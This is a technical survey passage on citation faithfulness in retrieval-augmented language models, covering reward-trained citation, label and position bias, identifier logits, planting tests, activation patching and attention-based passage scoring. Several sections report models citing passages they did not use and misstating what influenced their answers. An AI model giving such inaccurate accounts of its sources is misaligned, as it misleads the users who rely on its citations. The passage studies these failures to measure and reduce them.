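After training on the resulting 44,600 examples, the same Llama model reached an F1 of 72.0. Its citations also became shorter, averaging 85 tokens compared with 220 for GPT-4o. But the pipeline finishes each answer before looking for citations, so a model trained on its examples learns to cite text that fits a statement, whether or not that text led to the statement.

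Another way to improve citations is to sample several answers and keep the one with the best citations. Gao and colleagues did this with four ChatGPT answers per question, using an entailment model to rate the citations. This raised citation recall on ASQA from 73.6 to 84.8. The same entailment model both chose and scored the answers, which inflates the gain, but human raters also saw an improvement.

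Chuang and colleagues replaced the outside judge with a removal test. For a statement $r$ and a set of cited sentences $E$ from the input $S$, their reward adds two quantities: how far the statement's log-probability falls without the cited text, and how well it holds up with only the cited text. The probability under the full input cancels out:

$$\text{reward}(E) = \log p(r \mid q, E) - \log p(r \mid q, S \setminus E)$$

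Suppose the model gives the date of the coup a probability of 0.88 when the prompt contains only [2] and [4], and 0.11 when both are removed. Citing both then earns a reward of $\log(0.88/0.11) = \log 8 \approx 2.08$. If the probability is 0.70 with only [4] and 0.14 without it, citing [4] alone earns $\log(0.70/0.14) = \log 5 \approx 1.61$, so the reward is higher for citing the complete evidence.

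Chuang and colleagues started from the trained LongCite model, sampled ten candidate citations per statement and kept the one with the highest reward. Average F1 rose from 73.8 to 77.5. They then trained the model to prefer the better citations, using 2,000 documents with questions, and reached 77.9 without sampling candidates at answer time. Combining the training with sampling gave 79.1. The preferred citations were slightly longer, so the model could learn simply to cite more, and the researchers corrected for length during training. Without that correction, F1 on HotpotQA fell from 71.5 to 60.5.

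The reward measures whether the model used the cited passages, while the benchmark uses GPT-4o to judge whether they support the statements that cite them. The gains suggest that use and support often coincide on these tasks, but the reward has the weaknesses of removal tests. It encourages the model to cite every copy of a duplicated passage, and it can't distinguish between candidate citations for facts the model can state without the sources.

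*FineRef* (2026) trains a model to correct its own citations. The model writes an answer, classifies the error in each citation and revises. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for identifying the errors correctly, for the quality of the answer and citations, and for improving on its first attempt.

### Bias towards numbers and positions

Choosing a passage number resembles answering a multiple-choice question, and language models have biases on such questions that are unrelated to the content. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) distinguishes token bias, a preference for a label such as "A", from position bias, a preference for a place in the list. It identifies token bias as the stronger cause. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) argues that the evidence doesn't rule out a large role for position. When its experiments replaced the letters with rare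 symbols and shuffled them, the models still had preferences, which changed unpredictably. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) tested newer models by moving the correct answer through all four places. It found that some avoided option D, though this design can't separate the letter from the position.

A source's position also affects whether a model cites it. *What Gets Cited* (2026) reports 252,000 trials with six models, in which the four factors that most affected citation were position, topic match, price and recency. The 0.6 for "4" in the worked example may therefore partly reflect a preference for that digit or for the fourth place. A builder can check by shuffling the passages, assigning the numbers at random and scoring the same answer again, which takes one run per arrangement.

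Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *C2-Cite*, changed the marker itself. Normally, the model represents "[4]" by the same vectors whichever passage carries that number. In C2-Cite, each marker is a single token, and its vector is the average of the vectors of all the tokens in its passage. A small classifier first decides whether the next token should be a citation. If so, the model compares its internal state with the passage vectors:

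$$p_c = \text{softmax}(C z)$$

Here $z$ is the internal state after a learned transformation, and each row of $C$ is one passage's vector. This separates the decision to cite from the choice of passage, which the bracket-and-digit score combines. It also gives every passage a probability wherever the model cites, including passages the model doesn't choose.

With Llama-3-8B on ALCE, C2-Cite reached an average citation F1 of 53.2, compared with 32.8 for a model trained on the same data with ordinary markers and 50.3 for the best earlier method. Without the passage vectors, F1 on ASQA fell from 75.3 to 48.8. Because each passage vector is an average, it ignores word order and blurs details. Two reports of different coups in Kinshasa could have nearly the same vector even though only one contains the right date.

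### Reading identifiers at every answer token

A model can also score passages without writing their identifiers in the answer. *Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens* (Albarede, Moreno and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called LoDIT that uses logits, the raw scores a model gives tokens before converting them to probabilities. LoDIT labels each passage with an identifier such as "AA" or "BB" and reads the logits of these identifiers each time the model generates an answer token, so a 20-token answer with five passages yields 100 scores. In one example, when the model writes "rib", the correct passage's identifier ranks above the other passages' identifiers but is not among the 1,000 most likely tokens.

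Albarede and colleagues chose ten identifiers, from "AA" to "JJ", that are single tokens for Llama-3.1-8B and rare in ordinary text. They compared three ways of marking a passage with its identifier: before and after the whole passage, before and after each sentence, and before every word. Marking each sentence gave the best citations before training, but marking whole passages was best afterwards.

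Rare identifiers don't remove the biases, so LoDIT assigns them to passages at random and trains the model to produce specific logits. The training loss combines the usual loss for the answer text with the squared distance between each identifier's logit $l_k$ and its target $\hat{l}_k$:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1 - \alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ans}} + \alpha \sum_{j} \sum_{k} (l_{jk} - \hat{l}_k)^2, \qquad \alpha = 0.25$$

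The first sum runs over the tokens of a statement and the second over the identifiers. The targets are:

| What the identifier labels | Target logit |
|---|---|
| A passage that the training data cites for the statement | 4 |
| Another passage in the prompt | 2 |
| A randomly sampled passage | 0 |
| No passage in the prompt | −2 |

LoDIT cites a passage for a sentence if the logit of the passage's identifier exceeds 3 at more than 75% of the sentence's tokens. The threshold of 3 is halfway between the targets for cited and uncited passages. If no passage qualifies for any sentence in the answer, LoDIT replaces the answer with a refusal.

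The training against bias appears to work. After it, results were similar whether the identifiers were random or alphabetical, and whether the most relevant passage came first or last. Using the untrained model's logits lowered the overall score on ASQA from 70.9 to 55.1. The method also adds little delay because it uses numbers that the model computes anyway. The number of passages is a practical limit, as LoDIT had only ten identifiers, was trained on about five passages per question, and performed best with five.

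Albarede and colleagues tested LoDIT on Trust-Align, a refinement of ALCE whose overall score averages answer correctness, appropriate refusals and citation quality. The closest comparison to LoDIT is the same Llama model trained on Trust-Align's data to write ordinary citations.

| Dataset | Overall: LoDIT | Overall: written citations | Citation quality: LoDIT | Citation quality: written citations |
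|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 70.9 | 67.8 | 82.7 | 84.5 |
| QAMPARI | 47.6 | 43.5 | 41.9 | 51.1 |
| ELI5 | 48.9 | 44.2 | 53.3 | 39.9 |

LoDIT had the better overall score on all three datasets, but better citations only on ELI5. On QAMPARI, its lead came from answer correctness, where it scored 31.7 against 10.7. It was also trained on two additional datasets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading identifiers. These results give little reason to expect better citations from LoDIT than from written markers for short factual answers.

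### Whether identifier logits show use

Albarede and colleagues aim for faithful citations and claim that LoDIT's scores capture how much each passage causally influences each answer token. Their main results can't establish this, because Trust-Align's citation measure checks only whether the cited passages were in the prompt and support the statement.

Training also rewards the model for recognizing passages that support a statement, whether or not it took the statement from them. A model may have learned the date of the coup before it saw passage [4]. If the training data cites [4] for the date, the target identifier is 4 even if the model recalled the date instead of reading it in the passage.

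The targets also don't distinguish between the words of a statement. In "The coup took place on 28 March 2004", the identifier for [4] has the same target at "The" as at "28", although only the date depends on the passage. This may be why the threshold for citing a passage has little effect on the score. Lowering it from 75% to 25% of the tokens changed the overall score on ASQA only from 70.9 to 69.2. Albarede and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model is confident, but uniform targets would produce the same result.

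One comparison in the LoDIT paper resembles a removal test. It measures how an identifier's score changes when the passages are removed from the prompt, and its overall score on ASQA was only 50.4. But a removal test measures how the answer's probability changes, so this result is not evidence that LoDIT captures the model's use of passages better than removal does.

The identifier logits may still partly reflect where the answer came from, because the model computes them from the same internal state as the answer token, and that state may contain information about the source. A better test would compare two groups of correct answers whose cited passages support them equally well: answers whose probability falls sharply when the passage is removed, and answers whose probability barely changes. If the identifier logits are equally high in both groups, they track how well the passage supports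 the answer and do not even show whether the model needed the passage.

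## Whether written citations point to the evidence used

If a model cites the passages it used, its citations should not change when a few words of its answer appear in an irrelevant passage. Wallat and colleagues used this idea to test for post-rationalization, in which a model cites a passage that fits its answer even though the answer came from somewhere else.

### Planting the answer's words

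The planting test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question from retrieved passages and cites them.
2. The experimenter copies a few words from a cited statement and appends them to a passage that the model did not cite for it.
3. The model answers the question again, with the altered passage in its prompt.
4. The experimenter checks whether the model now cites the altered passage for the same statement.

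In one case, the model answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in *Rocky* and cited passages 1 and 2. The researchers then appended "Carl Weathers" to a text about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address and added that text to the prompt. The model gave the same answer with the same citations, but this time also cited the Nixon text.

The model was Command R+, which has 104 billion parameters and which Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations. It received five Wikipedia passages for each of 1,444 questions from Natural Questions (NQ), a collection of real users' questions. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, the published version of the study, give these counts:

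| Passage that received the words | Tests | Statement reappeared | Model cited the altered passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random passage retrieved for another question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| A passage the model had judged relevant but never cited | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| A passage the model had cited for a different statement | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The claim that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness overstates the result. The 57% is a share of tests with altered prompts, so it doesn't describe the citations that Command R+ writes in ordinary use. It also excludes tests in which the original statement did not reappear. With those included, the share is 39% of all 702 tests.

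Command R+ also cites an average of three of the five passages per statement, so the altered passage could be added to the original citations without replacing any of them, as happened with the Nixon text. The prompt format may contribute too, because it makes the model write the answer once without citations and then again with them.

### A control without planted words

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test with a stricter format and a control. Their prompt requires exactly one citation per sentence, so the altered passage can only gain a citation if the original passage loses it. They plant the four consecutive words of the sentence that have the most characters. After the second run, they find the sentence that best matches the original one and check its citation. The control uses the same prompt without the planted words, and the difference between the two rates is the effect of planting:

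$$\text{effect} = P(\text{cite} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cite} \mid \text{control})$$

For a passage that the first answer did not cite, the control rate is always zero, because deleting the planted words restores the original prompt and the model, which always picks the most probable token, repeats its original answer. In this main version of the test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct moved its citation in 14.0% of cases on NQ, 9.1% on QAMPARI, 14.8% on HAGRID and 2.9% on RAGTruth. The first three datasets, which use Wikipedia, together give 145 moved citations out of 1,123, or about one in eight. RAGTruth uses web pages and has longer answers, but the experiment can't show which difference lowers the rate.

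These rates are far below 57%, and the one-citation rule is a likely reason. The models differ as well, and Wallat and colleagues planted words only in uncited passages that the model had already marked as relevant, so the comparison doesn't show that Qwen cites more faithfully than Command R+.

The control matters most when the answer already cites the altered passage elsewhere. Suppose an answer cites [2] for Kinshasa being the capital and [4] for the date of the coup. An experimenter plants the date in [2] and counts any citation to [2] as a success. The model will probably still cite [2] for the capital, so the test can succeed even if the planted words had no effect. Khan and Bhuyan got raw rates of 79% to 90% by counting this way. But their control rate was 100%, because they had selected passages that the answer already cited, so the measured effect of planting was −10 to −21 percentage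 points. When they counted only citations on the matching sentence, the effect was 11 to 20 points, though only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate. The 55% for Command R+ doesn't have this flaw, since Wallat and colleagues checked the citation on the selected statement.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other groups had trained from the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. One agent, R-Search, was also rewarded for steps in its search. The table gives the effect of planting in percentage points.

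| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

No agent did significantly better than the original model. The only significant difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search did 3.0 points worse. The experiment could reliably detect differences of about seven points, so it could have missed a small improvement. It also gave every model the same five passages and turned off the agents' own searching, which they had been trained to do. Still, the result is unsurprising because none of the rewards depended on which passage the agent cited.

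The agents' reasoning also often fails to make proper use of the text they have just retrieved. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, used a language model to judge each reasoning step on this criterion. On HotpotQA, 56% of Search-R1's steps and 59% of ReSearch's passed. Adding rewards for faithful steps raised this score and improved the answers, which suggests that training can target faithfulness without making answers less accurate.

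### What a moved citation shows

The planting test assumes that the added words change the citation without changing where the answer comes from. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge this and note that checking it would require examining the model's internal states.

The assumption may well fail in some cases. Qwen answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about Ledger. When Khan and Bhuyan appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon featuring the Joker, Qwen cited the cartoon instead. The prompt told the model to use only the numbered passages, one of which now contained the start of the answer next to text about the Joker. If the model copied those words in the second run, the new citation correctly identifies a source, though a poor one. Khan and Bhuyan concede that such a citation could count as following the prompt,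 and they did not check by hand how often this applies. A text about Nixon with the name "Carl Weathers" added at the end is a clearer test, and with random passages of that kind Command R+ cited the altered passage only 12% of the time.

Even if the assumption holds, a moved citation doesn't show that the original one was unfaithful. Qwen may have taken the answer from the Ledger article in both runs and chosen its citation by matching words. A model can also pass the test with an unfaithful citation if it recalls the answer from memory and then cites the passage whose meaning fits best. The 14% on NQ is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of unfaithful citations. It shows that four planted words can be enough to change which passage the model cites, even when a better one is still in the prompt. To find out where an answer came from, an experimenter has to change the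 facts in the cited passage and see whether the answer changes to match, as Abbas and colleagues did.

Removing passages also tests more directly whether a model used them. *ProvenAI* gives an example in which a model correctly answered that Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality and cited exactly the two required articles. The researchers then removed each of the ten retrieved passages in turn. Removing any one of seven uncited passages changed the output, while removing one of the cited articles had little effect. But the researchers counted a change in citations as a change in output, so some of those seven passages may have affected only the citations. The example shows that even perfect citations may not match the passages that influenced the output, but a single example can't show how often this happens.

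### Swapping internal states between runs

Van Dort and Heuss studied what determines whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct cites a document. They gave the model short factual questions from the PopQA dataset, each once with a document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant document of similar structure. For "What is the capital of Uganda?", the relevant document was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." They instructed the model to cite the document only if it was relevant.

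After the answer, the model can either open a citation bracket or end the sentence. The researchers measured its preference by the difference between the logits of the two tokens, $d = \ell_{[} - \ell_{.}$, and then used a method called activation patching. It copies an internal state from one run into the other at a chosen layer and token, lets the model continue, and measures how much of the difference between the runs this transfers:

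$$\text{score} = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{irrelevant}}}{d_{\text{relevant}} - d_{\text{irrelevant}}}$$

If $d$ is 4 with the relevant document, −2 with the irrelevant one and 1 after patching, the score is 3/6, so the copied state restores half the preference for citing. Copying in the other direction shows which states the citation depends on.

Whether the model cited depended heavily on a match between names. An early layer adds information to the model's representation of "Uganda" in the document, and this information passes to "Uganda" in the question. The question's text is the same in both runs, yet replacing the internal state at that one word was enough to restore or break the citation. Attention heads in the middle layers then process the signal. Corrupting the output of one of them, head 8 in layer 15, removed more than 60% of the citing behavior. No single head could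 produce a citation, and restoring one typically recovered only 10% to 30% of the preference for citing.

The experiment can't fully distinguish whether the model recognizes a relevant document or just matches names. The relevant document both names Uganda and gives its capital, while the irrelevant one is about something else. Adding a document about Uganda's coffee exports would show whether the name alone triggers a citation.

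Van Dort and Heuss expected a faithful citation to depend strongly on the model's internal state at the answer token, here "Kampala", because information from the document should have reached the answer there. That state was not among the strongest influences on the citation, and they suggest that a separate process may produce the citation alongside the answer. The evidence is mixed, since they also describe a cluster of effects at the final answer tokens, where late layers combine earlier signals. They did not trace how the model produces the answer, so it is unknown how much the two processes overlap.

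They also strengthened or weakened the components they had identified. Multiplying the outputs of the components that promote citing by 1.2 restored over 90% of missing citations and hardly affected the answers. Multiplying the outputs of the components that citing depends on by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations, but 13 cases are too few to give a precise rate. On 6,808 HotpotQA questions, strengthening the components 1.2-fold raised the share of answers with exactly the right citations from 0.1% to 2.4%. The PopQA results are good evidence that a model's tendency to cite can change while its answer stays the same. The HotpotQA results are less clear, because the answers also improved, from 55% to 64% correct at the strongest setting.

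### Asking the model for its source

A separate citing process could still have information about where the answer came from. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four OLMo and Qwen3 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each model read a one-sentence document, answered a question and then reported whether the answer came from the document or from its own knowledge. Between the answer and the report, the researchers edited the model's cache, which stores the keys and values that let later tokens draw on earlier ones.

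Deleting or replacing the document's part of the cache never changed the models' reports, even though the models could quote the replacement. The researchers also swapped the cached states of the question and answer between runs that had the same question and answer but different documents. Every report then matched the run that the states came from. The models therefore did not produce their reports by comparing the finished answer with the document still in the prompt. This counts against the simplest account of post-rationalization, in which a model writes an answer and then searches the passages for a match. But the models only had to choose between "document" and "knowledge", which is easier than choosing among 20 passages.

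The cached information could reflect either that a relevant document was available or that the model used it. A model that reads that Paris is the capital of France and answers "Paris" names the document as its source, although it may have recalled the answer. In some runs, the researchers swapped only the states of the question, which the model computes before it writes the answer. Swapping in either direction changed 87% to 100% of reports in three of the four models and few in the fourth. Much of the information therefore exists before the model answers, which fits the name-matching signal in Llama. But the information also has some connection to whether the model uses the document. When Afendulev and colleagues shifted the states in the same direction while two of the models were answering, 51% to 85% of the answers switched between the document's fact and the remembered one.

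Models are poor at reporting whether they needed a piece of information. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, gave eleven leading models questions together with a user's suggested answer and asked them to state what they had relied on. They then removed the suggestion and sampled four new answers. They counted the suggestion as influential if at most one new answer still matched it, and as not influential if at least three did. The models' statements had a balanced accuracy of 0.50 to 0.66, where guessing scores 0.50. Most models rarely mentioned suggestions that had changed their answers. GPT-5 mini, however, named the suggestion in 71% of influential cases but also in 65% of the others.

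Training on these labels raised the balanced accuracy of four smaller open models from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. The training data also included retrieved passages. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84 on a separate set of passages containing arguments for wrong answers. A model can therefore learn to write attributions that reflect whether it needed the information, but the labels don't show whether it used information it didn't need.

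### What a high marker probability shows

*FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence on whether a marker's probability indicates support. Two Llama models wrote long reports from up to 15 documents, and a larger Llama model judged whether each cited document supported its statement. Of the 572 citations the 8-billion-parameter model wrote, 107 were false.

The researchers then looked for signs of false citations in the model's internal state $x$ at the citation digit. Each layer $l$ adds two updates to this state, one from attention and one from a feed-forward network, which applies knowledge stored in the parameters:

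$$x^{(l)} = x^{(l-1)} + v_{\text{attn}}^{(l)} + v_{\text{ffn}}^{(l)}$$

FACTUM computes four scores:

- the similarity between the citation token's final state and the document text to which it attends
- the share of attention that goes to the first token of the input
- the size of the feed-forward update
- the cosine similarity between the two updates, which is high when they point in the same direction

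A classifier using these scores ranked a random false citation above a random correct one with a probability of up to 0.737. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it flagged 69% of the false citations. However, only 33% of the citations it flagged were false, compared with 19% of all citations, so about two-thirds of the warnings would be wrong if the flags were displayed as warnings.

Perplexity, a confidence measure based only on token probabilities, scored 0.64 for the smaller model and 0.67 for the larger one. It differs from the geometric mean used to score markers, but the result suggests that confidence is related to support. A builder could use marker probabilities to decide which citations to check first, though not to accept or reject individual citations.

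In both models, correct citations came with larger feed-forward updates, which Dassen and colleagues interpret as stored knowledge confirming the document's content. If they are right, citations are most reliable when the fact is already stored in the model, which is also when it is hardest to tell from a removal test whether the model used the passage. However, the evidence is only correlational, and the labels record only whether the cited document supports the statement.

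A high marker probability shows that the model was likely to write that marker after a statement that was already fixed. If [4] scores 0.9 after "28 March 2004", the model may have taken the date from passage [4], recalled the date and matched it to the passage, or chosen the marker by matching the name "Kinshasa". The score can't distinguish these possibilities because it is computed without testing a prompt in which passage [4] is missing or gives a different date.

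A low probability doesn't show that the model didn't use a passage, either. If [4] and [5] report the same coup and the model is equally likely to cite either, each digit gets a probability of about 0.5, even if the model used both passages. Training on removal labels might make marker probabilities a better indicator of which passages a model needs, but a builder would have to confirm this with removal tests on that model.

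## Scoring passages by attention from the answer

Attention-based citation uses weights that the model computes while it writes a statement, whereas the probability of a citation marker describes a choice that the model makes after finishing the statement. The method therefore doesn't require a model that is good at writing citations or a prompt that asks for them. But it does need access to the model's internal computations, which companies selling closed models don't normally provide.

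### From attention weights to a score

For each token of the answer, every head has a weight for each token of each passage. A citation method adds up the weights within a passage and averages these sums over the answer's tokens. Buchmann and Gurevych define the score that head $d$ gives passage $s$ for response $r$ as

$$M_d(r, s) = \frac{1}{|r|} \sum_{t \in r} \sum_{u \in s} a_d(t, u)$$

Here $|r|$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $a_d(t, u)$ is the head's weight from response token $t$ to passage token $u$. Suppose the response "28 March 2004" has three tokens, and a head's weights on passage [4] total 0.60, 0.50 and 0.55 for those tokens. Its score for [4] is the average, 0.55. A head's scores for all passages add up to at most one, with any remaining weight on the instructions, the question and the answer so far.

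The position at which a builder reads the attention weights matters for short answers. A model predicts each token from the position before it, so the weights used to predict "28" are those at the last token before the answer, while those at "28" are used to predict "March". Cohen-Wang and colleagues define the weights as those the model applies when generating a token. The difference is small in a 50-token answer, but if the answer is "yes", the weights at "yes" show only what the model attended to after it had answered.

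A second step combines the heads in a weighted sum:

$$M(r, s) = \sum_d \theta_d\, M_d(r, s)$$

The choice of the weights $\theta_d$ can change the citations. Suppose a model has only two heads, with these scores for the coup question:

| Passage | Head A | Head B | Equal weights | Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1] | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.175 | 0.10 |
| [2] | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
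| [3] | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.06 |
| [4] | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

Scores from head A alone rank [4] first and [2] second, the two passages the answer requires. Head B favors [1], perhaps only because it comes first. Weighting the two heads equally ranks [4] first and [1] second, so a system that cites two passages would cite a distractor and leave out the passage about the capital. [2] overtakes [1] only when head A has more than about 71% of the total weight.

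### Equal, selected and learned weights

The simplest rule gives every head the same weight. Chen, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su (2024) introduced it in *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers* as in-context re-ranking (ICR), which sorts search results by relevance. They wanted to replace the practice of asking a language model to write out the ranking. Mistral 7B, a small open model, wrote rankings in the correct format only 34.3% of the time, whereas attention weights always yield a ranking.

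ICR originally uses attention from the tokens of the question. For citations, Buchmann and Gurevych use attention from the tokens of the answer instead, which can separate the sources of two statements in one answer. Attention from the question can't do this because it is the same whatever the model goes on to write. The drawback of using the answer is that the answer "28 March 2004" contains none of the words that connect the question to passage [2].

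Weighting all heads equally also includes those that mostly track the previous token, punctuation or position. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, therefore keep only a few heads. Their method, QRHead, uses questions with known relevant passages and measures how much attention each head directs from the question to those passages. It keeps the 16 highest-scoring heads in models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and 32 in a 70-billion-parameter model. In Llama-3.1-8B, 16 heads are 1.6% of the total.

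Researchers had already identified "retrieval heads" by a stricter test, which counts how often a head puts its largest weight on the token the model is copying. That test detects heads that copy explicit evidence, such as "28" from passage [4], but misses a head that connects "capital" to Kinshasa. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two tests shared only 8 of their top 32 heads. Zhang and colleagues then disabled each set and tested whether the model could retrieve a sentence hidden in a long text. Without the 32 QRHead heads it failed almost completely, while disabling the 32 copying heads did much less damage. This is causal evidence that the model needs the QRHead heads to find information, but it doesn't show that such a head's weight on one passage measures how much that passage influenced one answer.

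Cohen-Wang and colleagues learn a weight for every head. Their method, AT2, has a training phase of three steps:

1. The model writes answers to 2,000 training prompts.
2. For each answer, the method draws 32 random removals, which hide each part of the context with probability 1/2, and records the probability of the original answer under each.
3. It adjusts the head weights until the scores of the text that remains, added together, correlate as closely as possible with the recorded probabilities.

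As in ContextCite, $v_k$ is 1 if passage $s_k$ stays and 0 if it goes, and the method converts the probabilities to log-odds. The prediction for a removal $v$ is

$$\hat{f}_\theta(v) = \sum_k v_k \sum_d \theta_d\, M_d(r, s_k)$$

ContextCite fits one weight per passage and refits the weights for every answer, whereas AT2 fits one weight per attention head and reuses the weights for new answers. Training AT2 takes about 64,000 runs of the model, as many as ContextCite would need for 2,000 answers at 32 runs each, so a system that handles more answers than that soon saves computation by using AT2. The weights can be negative, in which case a head's attention to a passage lowers that passage's score.

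The learned weights differ between models. In Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini the large weights are mostly in the middle layers, while in Llama-3.1-8B they are spread more evenly. *Document Attribution* (Rawte, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) also found differences between layers when using attention to check citations with a much smaller model, flan-t5-small. Attention beat the baseline in most layers, but not in layer 4 or layers 8 to 11. A builder who changes the model therefore has to select or train the heads again.

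QRHead and AT2 also learn from different labels. QRHead uses the attention heads that point to passages an annotator considered relevant, so it is meant to find passages that support the answer. AT2 learns weights that predict the effect of removing text, which makes it a method for finding the passages the model used. Buchmann and Gurevych train both on the datasets of their benchmark, with 150 examples per dataset for QRHead and all available training examples for AT2, and judge both by support. A lower score for AT2 in such a test is therefore no evidence that it is worse than QRHead at finding the passages the model used.

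### One head and the option not to cite

*Reading Citations from Attention* (2026), an anonymous conference submission, uses a single head. To find it, the method has the model answer 200 questions about long documents, half of them Chinese and half English, and then scores every head:

1. An encoder, a model that turns text into vectors, compares each clause of an answer with each source sentence. The method pairs the clause with the most similar sentence.
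2. If the similarity is at least 0.7, a head earns credit for each token of the clause at which its most heavily weighted source token lies in the paired sentence.
3. If the similarity is 0.65 or less, the method treats the clause as having no source, and a head loses credit for concentrating on any one sentence.
4. The head with the highest average score becomes the citation head.

This is called a semantic probe because a head can get credit for attending to a paraphrase as well as to a copied phrase. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe selects head 18 in layer 13. Van Dort and Heuss found that a different head, head 8 in layer 15, has the largest influence on whether the same model cites, so attending to the evidence and producing a citation may involve different heads. The probe pairs each clause with only one sentence, so a head gets no credit for also attending to the passage about the capital.

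After the model has written an answer, the method averages the head's weights over the tokens of each clause, divides them by their total over the source text, and adds them up within each source sentence. Applied to passages instead of sentences, this gives shares $p_k$ that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{M_h(r, s_k)}{\sum_{m=1}^{n} M_h(r, s_m)}$$

The method then measures how widely the head spreads its attention by the normalized entropy

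$$U = -\frac{1}{\log n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} p_k \log p_k$$

$U$ is 0 if all the attention goes to one of the $n$ sources and 1 if every source gets the same share. The method cites a source if the source's share is more than half the largest share and $p_k - U$ is above −0.7. If no source passes, the clause gets no citation, which is appropriate for a transition such as "There are several points to consider".

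For head A in the worked example, the four shares are 0.06, 0.19, 0.06 and 0.69, and $U$ is 0.66. Passage [4] scores 0.69 − 0.66 = 0.03, well above the threshold, so the method cites it. Passage [2] is also required and has the second-highest share, but the decision rule discards it because 0.19 is less than half of 0.69. A builder who expects questions that need a chain of facts would do better to lower the one-half cutoff or always take a fixed number of passages.

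The threshold of −0.7 is lenient. With 400 source sentences, a clause whose attention is spread evenly over 70 of them still scores −0.695, and the method would cite all 70. Real attention is rarely so even, but the example shows that the threshold's effect depends on the number of source sentences. The researchers chose the threshold using 50 examples from the benchmark on which they report their results, so it may not suit other documents.

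Dividing by the total also discards the amount of attention the passages receive overall, before the method decides whether to cite. If head A's four weights were a tenth as large, with 92% of its attention outside the passages, the shares and the citation would be the same. The total attention to the passages might help distinguish a statement based on them from one the model recalled.

Still, the design choices helped on the benchmark. With Qwen2.5-7B, the full method had a citation F1 of 82.7, which fell to 78.9 without the entropy term and to 81.2 with the ten best heads averaged. All these figures measure support, as judged by GPT-4o. The paper describes its citations as faithful and as a trace of the evidence the model used, but it includes no removal test. Its limitations section discusses the unrelated subject of merging fine-tuned models, which suggests that the manuscript received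 little checking.

One of the paper's examples also looks less convincing on a close reading. The question was when the arena that hosted a hockey game was completed. A model trained to cite answered that the game took place at the Office Depot Center in Florida, "which was completed in 1998", and cited a sentence describing the arena. The attention method cited a sentence that places the game in that arena, and the paper presents this as a correction, but neither sentence, as quoted, gives the year of completion. The method did better in another example, where the answer was that a panel with a striding lion lined the way to the inner city of Babylon. It cited both the sentence linking the panel to the Ishtar Gate and the one linking the gate to Babylon.

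The wording of that second answer may have helped, because it repeats much of the question and so includes tokens that can attend to the passage for the earlier reasoning step. A builder could try the same with the coup question by asking for a full sentence, such as "The coup in Kinshasa, the capital of the DR Congo, took place on 28 March 2004". The words about the capital might then attend to [2], and the builder could score them separately from the date.

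### Passage length, the first token and calibration

Adding up the weights within a passage can favor long passages. Chen and colleagues argue that it doesn't, because each question token's weights add up to one, but a long passage can still receive a larger share of that total. For example, if a head puts a background weight of 0.0005 on every token, whatever its content, a 100-token passage gets 0.05 and a 400-token passage gets 0.20, which is more than the 0.15 that head A puts on [2].

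Dividing the sum by the passage's length favors short passages. Suppose two sentences each contain two relevant tokens, each with a weight of 0.3, and one sentence also has three tokens with no weight. Both sums are 0.60, but the average is 0.30 for the short sentence and 0.12 for the long one. In the single-head method, averaging instead of summing lowered F1 from 82.7 to 77.4. Summing therefore seems the better default, and splitting documents into passages of similar length removes most of its bias toward long passages.

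Many attention heads put a large share of their weight on the first token of the prompt, even if it carries no useful content. A head's weights must add up to one, so a head with little to retrieve at some step still has to put its weight somewhere. The first token usually belongs to the instructions, so this attention doesn't count toward any passage. But if the prompt begins with passage [1], all the attention on the first token counts toward that passage's score.

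Such heads have little influence on an equal-weight sum. A head that puts 0.95 of its weight on the first token can add at most 0.05 to the passages' total. But if a builder first rescales each head so that its passage scores add up to one, that head counts as much as head A, and a few hundred such heads could outweigh the useful ones. Combining the heads before rescaling is safer.

Calibration is meant to measure and remove such biases. Chen and colleagues run the model again with "N/A" in place of the question and subtract the resulting attention, token by token, so a comma that attracts attention under any question counts for little. They also leave out tokens whose calibrated score is more than two standard deviations below the document's mean. The second run adds only about 30% to the computing time, because the documents come before the question and the model can reuse its stored computations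 for them.

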